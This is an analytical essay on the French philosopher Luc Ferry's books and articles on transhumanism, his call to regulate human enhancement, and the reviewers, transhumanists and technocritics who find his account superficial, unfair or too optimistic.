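# Luc Ferry's place in French debate on transhumanism, and the criticisms of his views

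## What Ferry argues in his own books

Luc Ferry, born in 1951, is a French philosopher and secular humanist who writes largely for the general public. He was minister of education from 2002 to 2004, under President Jacques Chirac. In 2016 he published a book on transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology not only to cure disease but also to improve human capacities and lengthen life. He has continued to write and lecture about it. He holds that states should regulate such improvement rather than ban it or leave it unrestricted. Critics have called his treatment superficial, too trusting of technical progress and careless about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI).

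Transhumanists expect most from four fields, known as NBIC: nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Ferry includes AI and robotics under cognitive science. The fields converge in that one product, such as a chip behind the eye, may draw on several of them. An enhancement is an intervention that raises a capacity instead of restoring health, and the debate over transhumanism is mostly about whether enhancement is acceptable.

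Ferry devotes a chapter to three bioconservatives, who oppose transhumanism in principle: the Americans Francis Fukuyama and Michael Sandel and the German Jürgen Habermas. Vilaça (2022), in *Transumanismo*, a critical review of the Brazilian edition, sets out what Ferry takes from each. Sandel objects to the drive for mastery because people who treat their talents as something to engineer, and no longer as a gift, lose humility and solidarity with the less lucky. Habermas argues that parents who select a child's genes are planning another person's life and undermining that person's autonomy. Ferry raises four objections to Habermas and seems to think Fukuyama's reasons are far from the best available. He writes that the most serious worries come from plain good sense, above all the worry about medical risk. He is not much persuaded by that worry either, arguing that a consistent principle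 of precaution would have taken aspirin off the market.

### From repair to enhancement

Ferry lays out nearly the whole argument of *La révolution transhumaniste* (2016) in its introduction, which also opens the Spanish edition, *La revolución transhumanista*. He starts with an experiment of April 2015, in which Chinese geneticists tried to alter the genome of 83 human embryos. *Science* and *Nature* both rejected the resulting paper on ethical grounds. Ferry argues that techniques for cutting and pasting DNA have advanced very fast while politicians and most of the press focused on other things.

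Ferry begins by arguing that, since antiquity, medicine has had one model, repairing what illness has damaged. The Greek doctor restored harmony to the body much as the judge restored it to the city, and both worked between two fixed markers, the normal and the pathological. Transhumanists regard that model as out of date and want medicine to improve people as well as mend them. They add that it has long done so without admitting it. Cosmetic surgeons operate on ugliness, which is not a disease, and Viagra is hardly a cure in the old sense.

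Ferry's second step is to argue that nobody can draw a clean line between the two aims, since vaccines and drugs against the various forms of senility could fall on either side. He then reports a stronger claim, which he credits to the transhumanists, that the line has no moral value even where one can draw it. They like to illustrate this with two men, each about 1.45 metres tall. One is short because of a childhood illness, the other because his healthy parents are short too. Both suffer from their height in a society that prizes tall people. If suffering is what counts, they argue, a doctor has no reason to treat the first man and turn away the second.

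In 2016, Ferry grants the transhumanists that the border between curing and enhancing is vague, but he does not agree that it is worthless. Two pages after this passage, he counts the difference between the two among the distinctions on which everything depends.

Ferry's own example is retinitis pigmentosa, a genetic disease that slowly blinds people and affects, by his figure, about 40,000 in France. A German company has developed a microchip that a surgeon places behind the retina. The chip converts light into electrical signals, amplifies them and sends them through an electrode to the retina, from which they travel as usual along the optic nerve to the brain. Ferry cites an Englishwoman, blind since childhood, who had never seen her two daughters' faces and who felt like a child on Christmas Day after the operation. For Ferry, the case shows therapy passing imperceptibly into augmentation,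 because doctors who set out to cure a disease ended up creating a hybrid of human and machine.

The example doesn't fully support Ferry's point. The chip restores part of a blind woman's sight, which anyone would call repair, even if the means are new. Ferry partly concedes this when he coins the term "therapeutic augmentation" for such cases. He supplies the missing step in an interview with the magazine *L'Express* the same year, which Oliveira (2023) summarises in *Transumanismo, pós-humanismo e regulação, sob a ótica de Luc Ferry e intérpretes*. A chip that can correct a defect, he says, might one day also give its wearer the sight of an eagle. That would clearly be enhancement, and he thinks it dangerous because it would set off competition between people and create a biological inequality between those with the chip and those without it.

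### More human, or another species

Because he has made the border vague, Ferry needs another way to tell good uses from bad ones. He first separates real or at least seriously scientific projects, such as the chip, from the ideologies around them, which he calls sometimes detestable or even terrifying. He writes that speaking of a transhumanist nightmare is as stupid as speaking of transhumanist salvation. His test is whether a technique makes human beings more human, and better for that reason, or dehumanises them by producing a new species.

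The test corresponds to a division Ferry finds within the movement. One camp wants to improve the human species without giving up its humanity. He places it in a humanist tradition, running from Pico della Mirandola in the Renaissance to Condorcet in the Enlightenment, which held that human beings could perfect themselves without limit. The other camp, whose best-known figure is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, wants to create a successor to humanity, if necessary by merging people with machines far stronger and more intelligent than we are. This camp openly breaks with humanism. Vilaça calls the two camps biological transhumanism and cybernetic posthumanism.

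For Ferry, the two camps differ in their philosophy of consciousness as well as in their moral preferences. He describes posthumanists as materialists who think that mind and brain are one thing and that we are already machines, though living and very complicated ones. If they are right, a sufficiently intricate network of artificial neurons should one day produce consciousness and emotion. Ferry does not believe in such a machine, which he calls "strong AI" to distinguish it from the "weak" kind that plays chess or finds tumours without being aware of anything.

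The test works best at the extremes. It permits the retinal chip and the repair of a defective gene in an embryo, which Ferry says there are no reasonable grounds to oppose, and it rules out Kurzweil's successor species. But a person with an eagle's eyesight is still a person, and Ferry worries about inequality in that case, which is a different criterion. He never says which criterion should prevail when the two conflict.

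### The case for a longer life

Ferry openly sympathises with the transhumanists on ageing, but his 2016 book is more careful than his public remarks suggest. He first reports that many biologists consider the fight against death illusory, because natural selection does not favour keeping an organism alive once it has reproduced and raised its young. The geneticist Axel Kahn warns that a living body is a whole, so improving one part tends to cause damage elsewhere. Ferry admits that no experiment yet shows we can halt ageing, although research on fungi and fruit flies is progressing. He then presents the transhumanists' reply, which shifts the burden of proof to the sceptics. They argue that, given the discoveries made since Watson and Crick described the structure of DNA in 1953, sceptics cannot claim that delaying death will always be impossible. Ferry himself says that nobody knows whether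 it will be.

Ferry also considers the problems that much longer lives would bring: pension costs, more unequal access to the new medicine, boredom, and perhaps a loss of the desire to have children. He tends to think that people who love life would still be delighted and would be ingenious enough to cope. *La Revolución Transhumanista*, Parra Ferreras's (2021) review of the Spanish edition, quotes a more lighthearted version of this view, that living to 300 would be great because there are so many women to love and books to read.

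Ferry made his philosophical argument later, in *Qu'est-ce que le transhumanisme?* (2023), an article that returns to the book's subject and in which he sets Cicero against Rousseau. Cicero held that old age is part of the natural order, that nature is the best guide, and that a short life is long enough to live well. Rousseau thought that human beings are distinguished by their capacity to keep perfecting themselves, and he noticed that old age undoes everything they gain through it. Ferry sides with Rousseau. He argues that if education has no natural end, ageing is an obstacle to freedom, and the aim should be to prolong youth so that people can have experience and strength at the same time. To show that this is more than a billionaire's fantasy, he cites Shinya Yamanaka's 2007 work turning specialised adult cells back into stem cells. A result in cells is a long way from a healthy person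 of 150, and Ferry himself calls the work only a beginning.

### Why Uber is in the book

In the subtitle, Ferry promises to explain how "technomedicine" and the "uberisation" of the world will upend our lives, and he devotes a full chapter to Uber, Airbnb and the car-sharing firm BlaBlaCar. He knows the pairing looks odd and gives four reasons for it. Both developments depend on the same technologies, including big data, AI, robotics and 3D printing. Both give people control over what they used to accept as fate, whether the genetic lottery or the constraints of ownership and organised professions. Liberal politics drives both, from a mild social-democratic kind to the fiercest free-market kind. And both continue the long movement of Western democracies since the Enlightenment away from custom and inheritance. *L'éternité et après*, in the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin, describes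 the link more bluntly as an "Anglo-Saxon" ideology that whatever can be done should be done and that the state should stay out of it.

The second and fourth reasons are loose. In 2023 Ferry cites the replacement of arranged marriage by the love match as another instance of the same movement, but a movement defined that broadly would include much of modern life. The economic chapter does, however, contain an example of what he considers bad regulation. When UberPop, a cheap service using unlicensed drivers, set off protests by taxi drivers, the French authorities banned it. Ferry compares this to stopping the Amazon with a tea strainer. He does not side with the firms, though. The American writer Jeremy Rifkin had predicted that sharing networks would eclipse capitalism, but Ferry thinks they extend it by turning homes, cars and spare hours into merchandise.

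Ferry calls such conflicts tragic, in the Greek sense that both sides have a legitimate case. Thomé's *As mudanças da terceira revolução industrial*, a summary of Ferry's 2019 lecture in São Paulo, gives an example. Hotel owners complain that Airbnb hosts escape the fire rules, access rules and taxes that hotels face. The hosts answer that they have a spare room and an unemployed son. Ferry compares the two sides to Antigone and the king of Thebes in Sophocles' play. If both are right, ruling for one does not resolve the conflict, and the task is to set terms between them. He wants politics to approach enhancement in the same way.

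### What he asks of regulation

Ferry argues for regulation by ruling out both a total ban and complete freedom. If doctors could eradicate Alzheimer's disease, cystic fibrosis or Huntington's disease by making irreversible changes to the human genome, he says, hardly anyone would seriously refuse, and religious resistance would soon give way, as it has over assisted reproduction. He adds that 97 per cent of pregnant women who learn that their child may have Down's syndrome choose abortion, and infers that a liberal form of eugenics is already no longer taboo. He concludes that a total ban would not hold. Permitting everything, he argues, would risk creating "monsters", hybrids of human, machine and animal with nothing human left in them, and almost all of us recoil from that. Because both arguments concern what people will tolerate, they show that the two extremes are politically unstable,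 but not that they are wrong.

Ferry finds a precedent in four official reports. An American report of 2003 urged massive investment in NBIC and warned that less scrupulous countries might get ahead. *Beyond Therapy*, published the same year by President George W. Bush's bioethics council, argued that medicine should be limited to therapy. A 2004 European Union report favoured social and political improvement over biological improvement. A 2009 European Parliament report treated transhumanism as a fact and began to weigh its dangers against its benefits. Ferry endorses this last report, and in discussing it he gives his own formula of neither forbidding nor allowing everything.

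Ferry says little about what the rules should do. He wants them to set limits that are as intelligent and finely adjusted as possible, as states already set limits for the environment, the economy and finance. He expects this to be harder than in any other field, including ordinary bioethics, because the technologies change very fast, few politicians or voters understand them, and the companies and lobbies behind them are enormous. In 2016 he wanted the rules imposed internationally, and said that democracies must first understand what is happening to them. In the 2023 article he looks to the state and its laws to set the limits. He describes himself as an economic liberal who still expects the state to stand for the general interest against private ones, and who distrusts companies so powerful that they escape political control.

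Ferry's introduction does not list what the law should forbid. The closest it comes is the "monsters" passage, which is hard to apply because, by his own account, the woman with the retinal chip is already a hybrid of human and machine. The distinction therefore depends entirely on the words about having nothing human left. Ferry says plainly what he would allow, and he would certainly prohibit the making of a new species. He offers no threshold, licensing procedure or authority for the cases in between that a legislator would have to decide, such as sharper eyesight, added height or a cleverer child. Vilaça, who agrees with him that regulation is needed, remarks in passing that neither of them has a proposal for it.

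In his own summary of the book, Ferry speaks of rehabilitating "l'idéal philosophique de la régulation" (the philosophical ideal of regulation) in both medicine and the economy. He does not call this position "regulated transhumanism". The English label is convenient but somewhat misleading, because it implies that he is a moderate transhumanist, and in 2016 he was writing more as an observer of the movement than as a member.

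### What changed after 2016

Ferry has since moved closer to transhumanism. The introduction to his 2016 book presents it as a new ideology from the United States with its own sages and prophets, and counts Kurzweil's posthumanism as one of its two camps. The first chapter includes the search for immortality in its "ideal type", or composite portrait, of the movement. That year he also told *L'Express* that Kurzweil's project, however delirious, was too well funded to ridicule. *À quoi bon vivre deux cents ans ?* (Ferry, 2019), an article in the law and politics journal *Pouvoirs*, instead separates transhumanism from a posthumanism that depends on strong AI. In 2023 he called posthumanism a fantasy of no great interest that critics bring up to have an easy opponent, and said that genuine scientists founded transhumanism, "pas des idéologues" ("not ideologues"). He published a separate book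 on AI in 2025.

The new definition has six parts: medicine should improve people as well as treat them; people should live longer in good health; society should correct natural inequalities as well as social ones; nature is neither sacred nor a moral model; individuals should choose what fate used to impose; and immortality is out of reach. Ferry attributes several of these ideas to the transhumanists, but he now argues for them himself. In his view, doctors must replace a faulty gene that causes a grave illness if they can, and he sees no reason to refuse a better heart than the one his parents gave him. He asks why we should deny human beings what we already do for a grain of maize.

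Ferry has nearly reversed his emphasis on inequality. In 2016 he saw danger in a chip that would give people an eagle's eyesight, because it would divide them biologically. In 2023 he presents genetic techniques chiefly as a remedy for inequalities people are born with. Both views can be right, depending on who gets the treatment, which is a question for regulation. In the 2023 article he says only that the law must regulate transhumanism, as it does every liberty.

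## How reviewers and defenders of transhumanism judge his account

The most detailed case for calling Ferry superficial comes from Vilaça, a researcher at the Oswaldo Cruz Foundation in Rio de Janeiro. He describes the 2016 book as a flight over a large subject with a few low passes, and gives seven "warning signs" for readers new to the subject. He fairly limits himself to criticising what Ferry wrote, not what he left out. He does not oppose enhancement. He regards Fukuyama's arguments as religious and driven by exaggerated fear, and he can imagine a society that permits enhancement without leaving it to the market. His complaint is therefore that Ferry is unfair to transhumanists, which is nearly the opposite of the charge that Ferry trusts technology too much.

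### Opponents first, in religious language

On the second page of his introduction, Ferry names Fukuyama, Sandel and Habermas as thinkers who saw what was at stake. Vilaça asks why a book on transhumanism should start with its opponents, as if transhumanists had not noticed the dangers. He adds that transhumanists do not favour all enhancement, whereas bioconservatives oppose all of it. Nicholas Agar, whom he places on the side that rejects a general ban, has written against radical enhancement and against using biology to make people more moral.

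The order of names matters little, because Ferry begins his first chapter with two transhumanists, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom and the British philosopher Max More, and discusses the movement's own declaration there. The objection is stronger against the second chapter, which is titled as a contest between bioconservatives and "bioprogressives" but is mostly about the three bioconservatives.

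Vilaça also thinks that Ferry's talk of prophets, sages and clerics passes judgement before the reader has seen any evidence. Ferry does judge too early, but comparing transhumanism to religion is common, even among people who know the movement well. Deprez (2018), in *Humain, transhumain*, asks how Ray Kurzweil's forecast of an immortal "human 2.0" by 2045 differs from a religious prophecy. Marc Roux, president of the Association française transhumaniste (AFT), calls the Singularity a spiritual eschatology in his talk *Entre le désir d'améliorer l'homme et la peur de le perdre* (2017). The Singularity is the idea that AI will soon carry civilisation past a point beyond which nothing is imaginable. Ferry's vocabulary suits Kurzweil's camp, but he wrongly applies it to the whole movement in the same introduction that divides the movement in two.

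### American or British

Ferry also calls transhumanism American, but Vilaça objects that scholars linked to Oxford developed it from Britain over the twentieth century. Vilaça notes that Bostrom taught at Oxford and More studied there, and argues that Google's money shows only how far the idea has spread in the United States.

Roux, who has no reason to favour Ferry, gives a different account. He attributes the first use of the word to the British biologist Julian Huxley after the Second World War, but traces the present movement to libertarian California in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Max More belonged to that circle and wrote its founding manifesto. Europeans became prominent later, when Bostrom and the English philosopher David Pearce launched the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. France also had forerunners. Deprez (2020) mentions the novelist Michel Butor, who used the word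 "transhumanism" for a project of recovering animal virtues and inventing mechanical ones, before an engineering vision arrived from the United States in the 1960s. Ferry is roughly right about where the organised movement began, but its ideas have broader origins than he suggests.

Ferry's 2023 claim that genuine scientists founded the project is harder to defend. The founders in Roux's history are mostly philosophers, along with the American sociologist James Hughes. In *Malédiction des objets absents*, a thesis based on long fieldwork inside the AFT, Dorthe (2019) describes transhumanists more as an audience for the promises of science than as engineers. Ferry's description fits ageing researchers such as Yamanaka, but studying ageing does not make someone a transhumanist. Dorthe also complains that public debate overlooks the activists and points vaguely to distant powers such as Silicon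 Valley. Ferry does something similar in the 2023 article when he says that American and Chinese technology companies steer the movement with billions of dollars.

### Healing and habit

Ferry states that transhumanists consider the old medical model obsolete. Vilaça replies that they want to add to therapy rather than abandon it, since they regard it as one form of enhancement. The two disagree less than they seem to, because if transhumanists deny that there is a line between therapy and enhancement, as Vilaça says they do, then a model built on that line is obsolete for them, even though healing is not. Ferry himself says in his 2023 article that nobody proposes to give up therapeutic medicine.

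The fifth sign concerns Ferry's claim that almost all of us have a spontaneous tendency, formed by a long Judeo-Christian or humanist tradition, to think that medicine should cure people and never improve them. Vilaça answers that a tendency formed by tradition is not spontaneous, and that we cannot infer what medicine is for from a widespread belief about it. The first point is correct. The second mistakes Ferry's purpose, since he is describing a prejudice, not relying on it. In 2023 he complains that this first reaction of fear gives critics of transhumanism an advantage before anyone has thought about it. Ferry's historical claim is weaker than his psychological one, because his own example of purely therapeutic medicine is the Greek doctor, who owed nothing to Judaism or Christianity.

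Vilaça's criticism of the composite portrait of transhumanism in Ferry's first chapter is more convincing. The portrait's features include free choice in eugenics, rejection of nature as a limit, the search for immortality, faith in science, a materialist and atheist rationalism, egalitarianism, and an appeal to prudence and democracy. Vilaça finds some of this simplified and some of it untrue. He says that transhumanism does not require atheism and that transhumanists do not suppose science will answer every human question. A composite portrait may exaggerate, but it should not treat a trait that many members lack as a defining one, and Dorthe's survey of the movement includes religious transhumanists.

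Materialism is also less closely linked to the dream of immortality than Ferry suggests. He explains the dream by arguing that people who think the mind is a machine expect to copy it. But Roux reports that many AFT members reject absolute immortality because they are materialists. They argue that a mind that depends on a finite physical support can never be certain of lasting forever, and that a copy of a person on a computer would probably be someone else.

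### Who has the better arguments

The sixth sign, about Ferry's appeal to good sense and his remark about aspirin, is the most damaging. Vilaça finds it odd that specialists offer nothing better than what anyone could think of. He calls it a truism that new techniques carry risks, and points out that Bostrom, Agar and the Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu have all written about misuse. Readers need to know who has the stronger reasons for permitting or forbidding enhancement, and Vilaça thinks Ferry barely addresses this. Ferry concludes that the discussions opened by the critics of transhumanism are far from over.

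This is somewhat harsh, since Vilaça himself calls Ferry's four objections to Habermas pertinent. But refuting one opponent of enhancement does not establish how much enhancement to allow. Ferry's idea of tragic conflict does not justify skipping the comparison either, because two legitimate cases can still differ in strength. Even on precaution, he offers less than some transhumanists do. Roux defends a reasonable precautionary principle and wants far more risk testing before new products go on sale than companies now do, a position the aspirin joke leaves out.

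Vilaça supports Ferry's call for regulation. He wants the rules to apply worldwide and, for some techniques, to be in place before the techniques become available, but he has little hope that states will be able, or even willing, to restrain the companies.

### Readers who disagree about his tone

Parra Ferreras, of the Complutense University of Madrid, took nearly the opposite view of the same book. In her two-page review, she finds no faults and praises Ferry for defining transhumanism clearly and simply, in barely 200 pages, as a project to improve humanity physically, intellectually, emotionally and morally. She finds his tone neutral because he presents both the attractions of the idea and the fears of its critics, and she values that his references include authors he disagrees with. She also likes how the questions he asks himself help the reader through the harder passages.

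Vilaça's case against Ferry's neutrality is better supported than Parra Ferreras's case for it, because he quotes the words he objects to. Her only evidence is that Ferry reports both sides, which a writer can do in loaded language, and later in her review she calls his tone critical. Both find the book a useful introduction to the subject, and their agreement carries more weight because Vilaça was looking for mistakes.

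Reviews like these are useful for checking a summary against the literature it summarises, but they are poor evidence of how specialists in general regard Ferry. Both reviewers also worked from translations, which matters when the complaint is about word choice. A review of the 2016 book cannot settle questions about his later position.

Two reviewers in the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin read Ferry very differently. One, reviewing Ferry's own book, shares the fears and reservations of a "very humanist" Ferry and opens with the prospect of an old dream coming true as a nightmare. The other, reviewing a book hostile to transhumanism by Jacques Testart and Agnès Rousseaux, names Ferry in passing as a partisan of transhumanism. This reviewer says Ferry believes that the revolution is inevitable, that we must tear ourselves away from nature, and that we should settle into a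 world where a human being is only an algorithm.

The first reviewer places Ferry on the "nightmare" side, though he had rejected that word. The second is nearly right about inevitability, since Ferry argues that a total ban would not hold, and about nature, which he refuses to treat as sacred. But this reviewer wrongly attributes the idea of the algorithm to Ferry, when it belongs to the materialists he argues against.

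Ferry's way of writing helps to explain the confusion. He sets out transhumanist arguments at length and with some relish before giving his own view, so a hurried reader can mistake exposition for agreement. His views also vary with the subject. He is enthusiastic about longer life but worried about giving people an eagle's eyesight, so a reader's impression of him depends on which pages they remember. A third item, *La révolution transhumaniste est-elle réellement en marche ?*, introduces a podcast in which Ferry is simply a guide to the question of whether transhumanism continues the Enlightenment or amounts to a "materialist tsunami". "Guide" is probably also the fairest description of his role in 2016.

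### Ferry beside the transhumanists

The Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois offers the best example of a fuller treatment. His *Esquisse d'une caractérisation philosophique du transhumanisme* (2015) sets aside the prophecies and excesses, much as Ferry does, and treats what remains as a complete philosophy. Hottois defines transhumanism as encouraging people to use material technologies, voluntarily and indefinitely, to improve their physical, cognitive and emotional capacities. The word "indefinitely" separates him from Ferry, who wants to stop before enhancement produces another species. According to Deprez's summary of his 2017 book, Hottois holds that human beings are natural cyborgs with no fixed nature, and that enhancement is both an individual right and a collective duty. He accepts the materialism that Ferry rejects, and takes seriously the idea of copying a mind onto a machine,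 which Ferry finds absurd.

Ferry and Hottois also discuss the same official reports. Ferry looks among them for a middle way between prohibition and permission, while Hottois is more interested in the picture of humanity behind each one. In *Humanisme, transhumanisme, posthumanisme* (2013), Hottois argues that the European report of 2004 rests on a humanism that takes account of history but hardly of evolution, and so allows for human improvement only through education, better institutions and better surroundings. He calls the evolutionary view dangerous too, because people could apply it brutally and end in barbarism, but he thinks a well-understood transhumanism can bring humanism up to date. Ferry takes his idea of human perfectibility from Rousseau, who wrote a century before Darwin. In 2023 he uses Darwin to show that nature is no moral guide, but does not ask how evolution affects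 the idea of a humanity that we should preserve.

Deprez argues against Hottois that a right not to enhance oneself means little if people must compete for jobs, because those who refuse will fall behind. Ferry worried about such competition in 2016, but in 2023 he praised transhumanism for giving individuals more freedom and did not answer the objection.

The AFT's position is closer to Ferry's. Its members call themselves technoprogressives, roughly meaning left-wing transhumanists, and give central importance to health, the environment and social equality. Roux says surveys of the international association's roughly 2,000 members found that more than 40 per cent were technoprogressives and about 20 per cent were libertarians. Without naming Ferry, he accuses French commentators of describing the movement as it was when it began in California. This is only partly true of Ferry, whose 2016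 account of the movement includes egalitarianism and democratic debate.

By 2023, Roux's views overlap considerably with Ferry's. Both want longer healthy lives and a fight against natural inequalities, and both doubt that anyone will become immortal. But Roux welcomes new senses and bodies partly merged with machines, whereas Ferry feared a chip that sharpened eyesight. Roux also thinks a conscious mind could exist on a non-biological medium in the long run, which Ferry firmly rejects. They also differ on how to make people less savage. Ferry hopes that longer lives will give people time to learn. Roux notes that our brains have not changed in 200,000 years, and he hopes neuroscience will let us moderate our aggression and widen our empathy.

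Roux also disputes the meaning of "posthuman", the word on which Ferry's main distinction depends. He says American transhumanists use it to mean only a greatly enhanced human being, while many French-speaking critics take it to mean something that comes after humanity and must be inhuman. Ferry uses it in the second sense. This is legitimate, and Deprez confirms that usage varies, but some people whom Ferry would call transhumanists therefore describe their own goal as posthuman.

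Laurent Alexandre, a urologist who founded the health website Doctissimo, is the best-known French advocate of a much bolder programme than Ferry's. *Portrait d'un transhumaniste iconoclaste* reports that he is convinced technology will lead to embryo selection, "positive eugenics", stronger brains and lives of a thousand years. Ferry speaks of 130 to 150 years as a first goal. When a study suggested limits to life expectancy, Alexandre dismissed it in *Le Quotidien du Médecin*, comparing it to an 1830 forecast that nobody would ever travel faster than a galloping horse.

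Ferry and Alexandre also differ over eugenics. "Yes, transhumanists are eugenists," Alexandre says in Gènéthique's *Transhumanism*. Ferry accepts the word only in the sense of repairing what nature has done to the weak instead of eliminating them, which he considers the reverse of its historical meaning. Yet Alexandre also calls for international regulation, to stop people from travelling to wherever the rules are loosest. A demand for regulation is therefore not enough to distinguish Ferry's position from Alexandre's far more radical one. The transhumanist label does not help much either, because Alexandre, according to Roux, avoids it for tactical reasons.

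### An introduction for the public

Ferry's best defence is that he wrote an introduction. In the 2023 article, he says that the transhumanist literature is difficult, mostly in English and beyond the reach of the general press, and that his book supplies references and many translated passages. Others have used his work as an introduction. In the public talk *Le transhumanisme en questions*, Mazauric, an emeritus professor, acknowledges a debt to both Ferry and Testart, one of transhumanism's fiercest opponents.

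Ferry's book is short and written for the general public, so it cannot do what Hottois does in 320 pages. This defence answers any complaint about omissions, and Vilaça, who did not ask for that much detail, still recommends the book to beginners. But the defence does not excuse errors or slanted wording, because beginners are the readers least able to correct them. It also does little to excuse Ferry's failure to say who argues better, since an author who recommends a policy to the public should explain his reasons. The defence hardly applies to his 2023 article, which he wrote as an advocate in an academic journal. In it he tells critics to read the founders of transhumanism, but his own account of its founding is partly wrong.

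## Philosophers, Catholic thinkers and technocritics against his middle position

Vilaça thinks Ferry is unfair to transhumanists, but other French-language writers think that anyone who hopes to regulate enhancement has conceded too much. They object to techno-optimism, the belief that technical progress will do more good than harm and that its harms can be managed. Few name Ferry, and most argue against positions like his or against transhumanism as a whole.

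Ferry is not optimistic about everything. In the introduction to the 2016 Plon edition of his book, he writes that scientific progress can have admirable or appalling effects. He also rejects, as a fantasy of omnipotence, the maxim that whatever is scientifically possible must become real. If he is too optimistic, it is about whether a much longer life is worth wanting, whether doctors can provide it without seriously damaging the body, and whether states can control the companies involved.

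### Two objections that Ferry reports himself

When Ferry told the philosopher André Comte-Sponville about his plan for the book, Comte-Sponville replied that old age and death are not diseases. Ferry agrees, but quotes Comte-Sponville's own *Dictionnaire philosophique*, which defines ageing as wear that reduces our power to exist, think and act, and asks who would not rather stay young. Ferry asks why we should not treat ageing as an evil to remove as far as possible if nearly everyone would prefer not to age.

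This is a good answer to the objection as Comte-Sponville put it, because a condition need not be a disease to be worth fighting. Comte-Sponville has since given a better reason, in his foreword to *L'avenir du posthumanisme ou les limites de l'humain* (2023), a lecture by the philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier. He quotes Montaigne, who thought it impossible and monstrous to hope to stride further than our legs can reach. Comte-Sponville grants that this is becoming less impossible. He says it is up to us to decide whether it is monstrous, individually through morality and together through politics and law, worldwide if possible. He opposes Ferry's goal because he wants a humanism that accepts human limits, but he recommends almost the same way of deciding.

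Ferry also accepts the geneticist Axel Kahn's warning that improving one part of the body may damage another, then says that equally serious scientists take a different view. But the disagreement he describes is over whether life can be greatly lengthened, while Kahn was warning about the damage such changes might cause. Ferry's next example even supports Kahn, because he suggests that research on cancer cells may one day teach us to control biological time, but notes that these cells kill us because they are immortal.

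Kahn's objection does not rule out the project, since every medicine disturbs the body somewhere. In the discussion after his lecture *L'avenir du transhumanisme* (2019), the mathematician and philosopher Olivier Rey usefully distinguishes treating illness from enhancement. The graver the illness, the more risk a patient can reasonably accept, but endangering one's health for a doubtful enhancement is another matter. Ageing fits neither case well, because it is not a disease but ends in death. A regulator would have to decide how much risk a healthy sixty-year-old may run for ten more good years, and Ferry's remark about aspirin does not help answer that question.

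### Besnier on escaping the human condition

In 2016, Ferry credited only thinkers working outside France with seeing what was at stake, and added that French intellectuals, with rare exceptions, seemed wholly ignorant of the new technologies. But Besnier had published *Demain les posthumains* in 2009 and deserved credit alongside Fukuyama, Sandel and Habermas.

In his 2023 lecture, which does not mention Ferry, Besnier argues that transhumanists want to replace birth with manufacture and to abolish suffering, illness, ageing and finally death. He says these things make up the human condition, so wanting to be rid of them all amounts to wanting the end of human beings. He explains the wish partly through the "Promethean shame" that the German philosopher Günther Anders described in the 1950s. Anders thought that people feel inferior to the machines they have made and envy manufactured products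 because a factory can always make another. Besnier concludes that transhumanists are not heirs of the Enlightenment, since progress would preserve humanity and they want to break with it.

Ferry seems not to have answered Besnier directly, but his 2023 article contains a reply. He wants only a longer life, and someone who lives to 150 has still been born and will still fall ill at times and die. Besnier's conclusion applies to people who want all these changes together, and Ferry does not.

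Another of Besnier's arguments is more relevant to Ferry. In *L'offensive transhumaniste contre la naissance* (May 2019), he argues that ethics involves more than weighing an innovation's benefits against its drawbacks. Following Aristotle, he asks whether we would live better with the innovation, and he complains that people now care more about living longer than about living well. He thinks vulnerability opens us to communication, empathy and desire.

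Ferry has an idea of living well, since he wants people to live longer so that they can go on learning. But he doesn't explain what fragility might be good for. Besnier's position is also incomplete. He will not oppose assisted reproduction or recommend giving up ultrasound scans, so he doesn't say where respect for vulnerability should stop a doctor.

### Signs, signals and the dispute with Alexandre

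Besnier also debated Laurent Alexandre in the book *Les robots font-ils l'amour ?* (2016). The two agree that technology is neither good nor bad in itself and that everything depends on how people use it. Besnier calls Rousseau's definition of man as a perfectible being the only one beyond dispute, and on this point he agrees with Ferry.

Alexandre and Besnier disagree about what counts as improvement. Alexandre thinks that countries willing to raise their children's intelligence could gain a considerable geopolitical advantage. He cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that selecting embryos could add 60 IQ points to a population within a few decades. He also reports that 13 per cent of French people approve of raising children's IQ by acting on the fetus, compared with 39 per cent of Chinese people. Besnier answers that this fixation on IQ rests on a very narrow idea of intelligence, and that increased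 performance is not the improvement worth wanting.

Besnier's answer depends on distinguishing signs from signals. A sign calls for interpretation and another sign in reply, as in a conversation, while a signal calls only for a reaction. He thinks digital culture reduces signs to signals, and in 2023 he said that chatbots only seem to use signs. He thinks intelligence includes resisting automatic responses, and that humans are distinctive in doing useless things such as writing poetry. His extreme example is the British cyberneticist Kevin Warwick, who would like to replace language with direct connections between brains.

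Ferry could accept most of this argument. He denies that the mind is a machine, and he hopes that longer lives will make people less ignorant and less savage, which an IQ test does not measure. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to Alexandre and Warwick than to him.

Besnier's politics are also close to Ferry's. He recalls the myth in Plato's *Protagoras*, in which Zeus sent people the art of politics because they would not have survived with only fire and crafts. He takes it to mean that we must deliberate about what to do with our tools. Lejeune's (2017) review, *Laurent Alexandre et Jean-Michel Besnier. Les robots font-ils l'amour ?*, mostly sides with Besnier and quotes his view that technology can be slowed only from outside, by reflection and political speech. But Lejeune asks what counterweight could possibly prevail against Google, a question Ferry also has to answer.

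### Why enhancement attracts people

Rey, who does not mention Ferry either, attributes the appeal of enhancement to fear of the future. People once expected an endless future, he argues, and now doubt that there will be one. He recalls that Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline introduced the idea of the cyborg in 1960, when they proposed altering astronauts' bodies because space is uninhabitable. Rey thinks enhancement now promises to adapt people in the same way to an Earth that is becoming less habitable. He finds support in Bostrom, who considers four possible futures for humanity and thinks extinction and posthumanity are the likely ones in the long term. Rey calls this attitude technological survivalism.

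This may describe Bostrom, but most people need no such reason to want more healthy years. After Besnier's lecture, Claude Habib, an emeritus professor, called the promise hard to refuse, since nobody wants to suffer, grow old or be ill. Even if fear explained the wish, that would not make the treatment bad.

Rey's argument about competition is harder to answer. It sharpens Deprez's objection that people who refuse enhancement will fall behind. Heavy doping damages an athlete's health and shortens life, but if winning is the only way out of poverty, an athlete may live longer by doping than by staying poor. Each athlete then has a good reason to dope, even though all of them would be better off if none did. Rey applies the same reasoning to countries. Europeans with rifles and gunboats colonised peoples who had bows and spears, and a society that left the technological race today would risk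 a similar fate.

Rey's athlete chooses, but under pressure that only a rule binding every competitor could remove. This supports regulation, especially the international rules Ferry wanted in 2016. It also weakens his claim that enhancement makes individuals freer.

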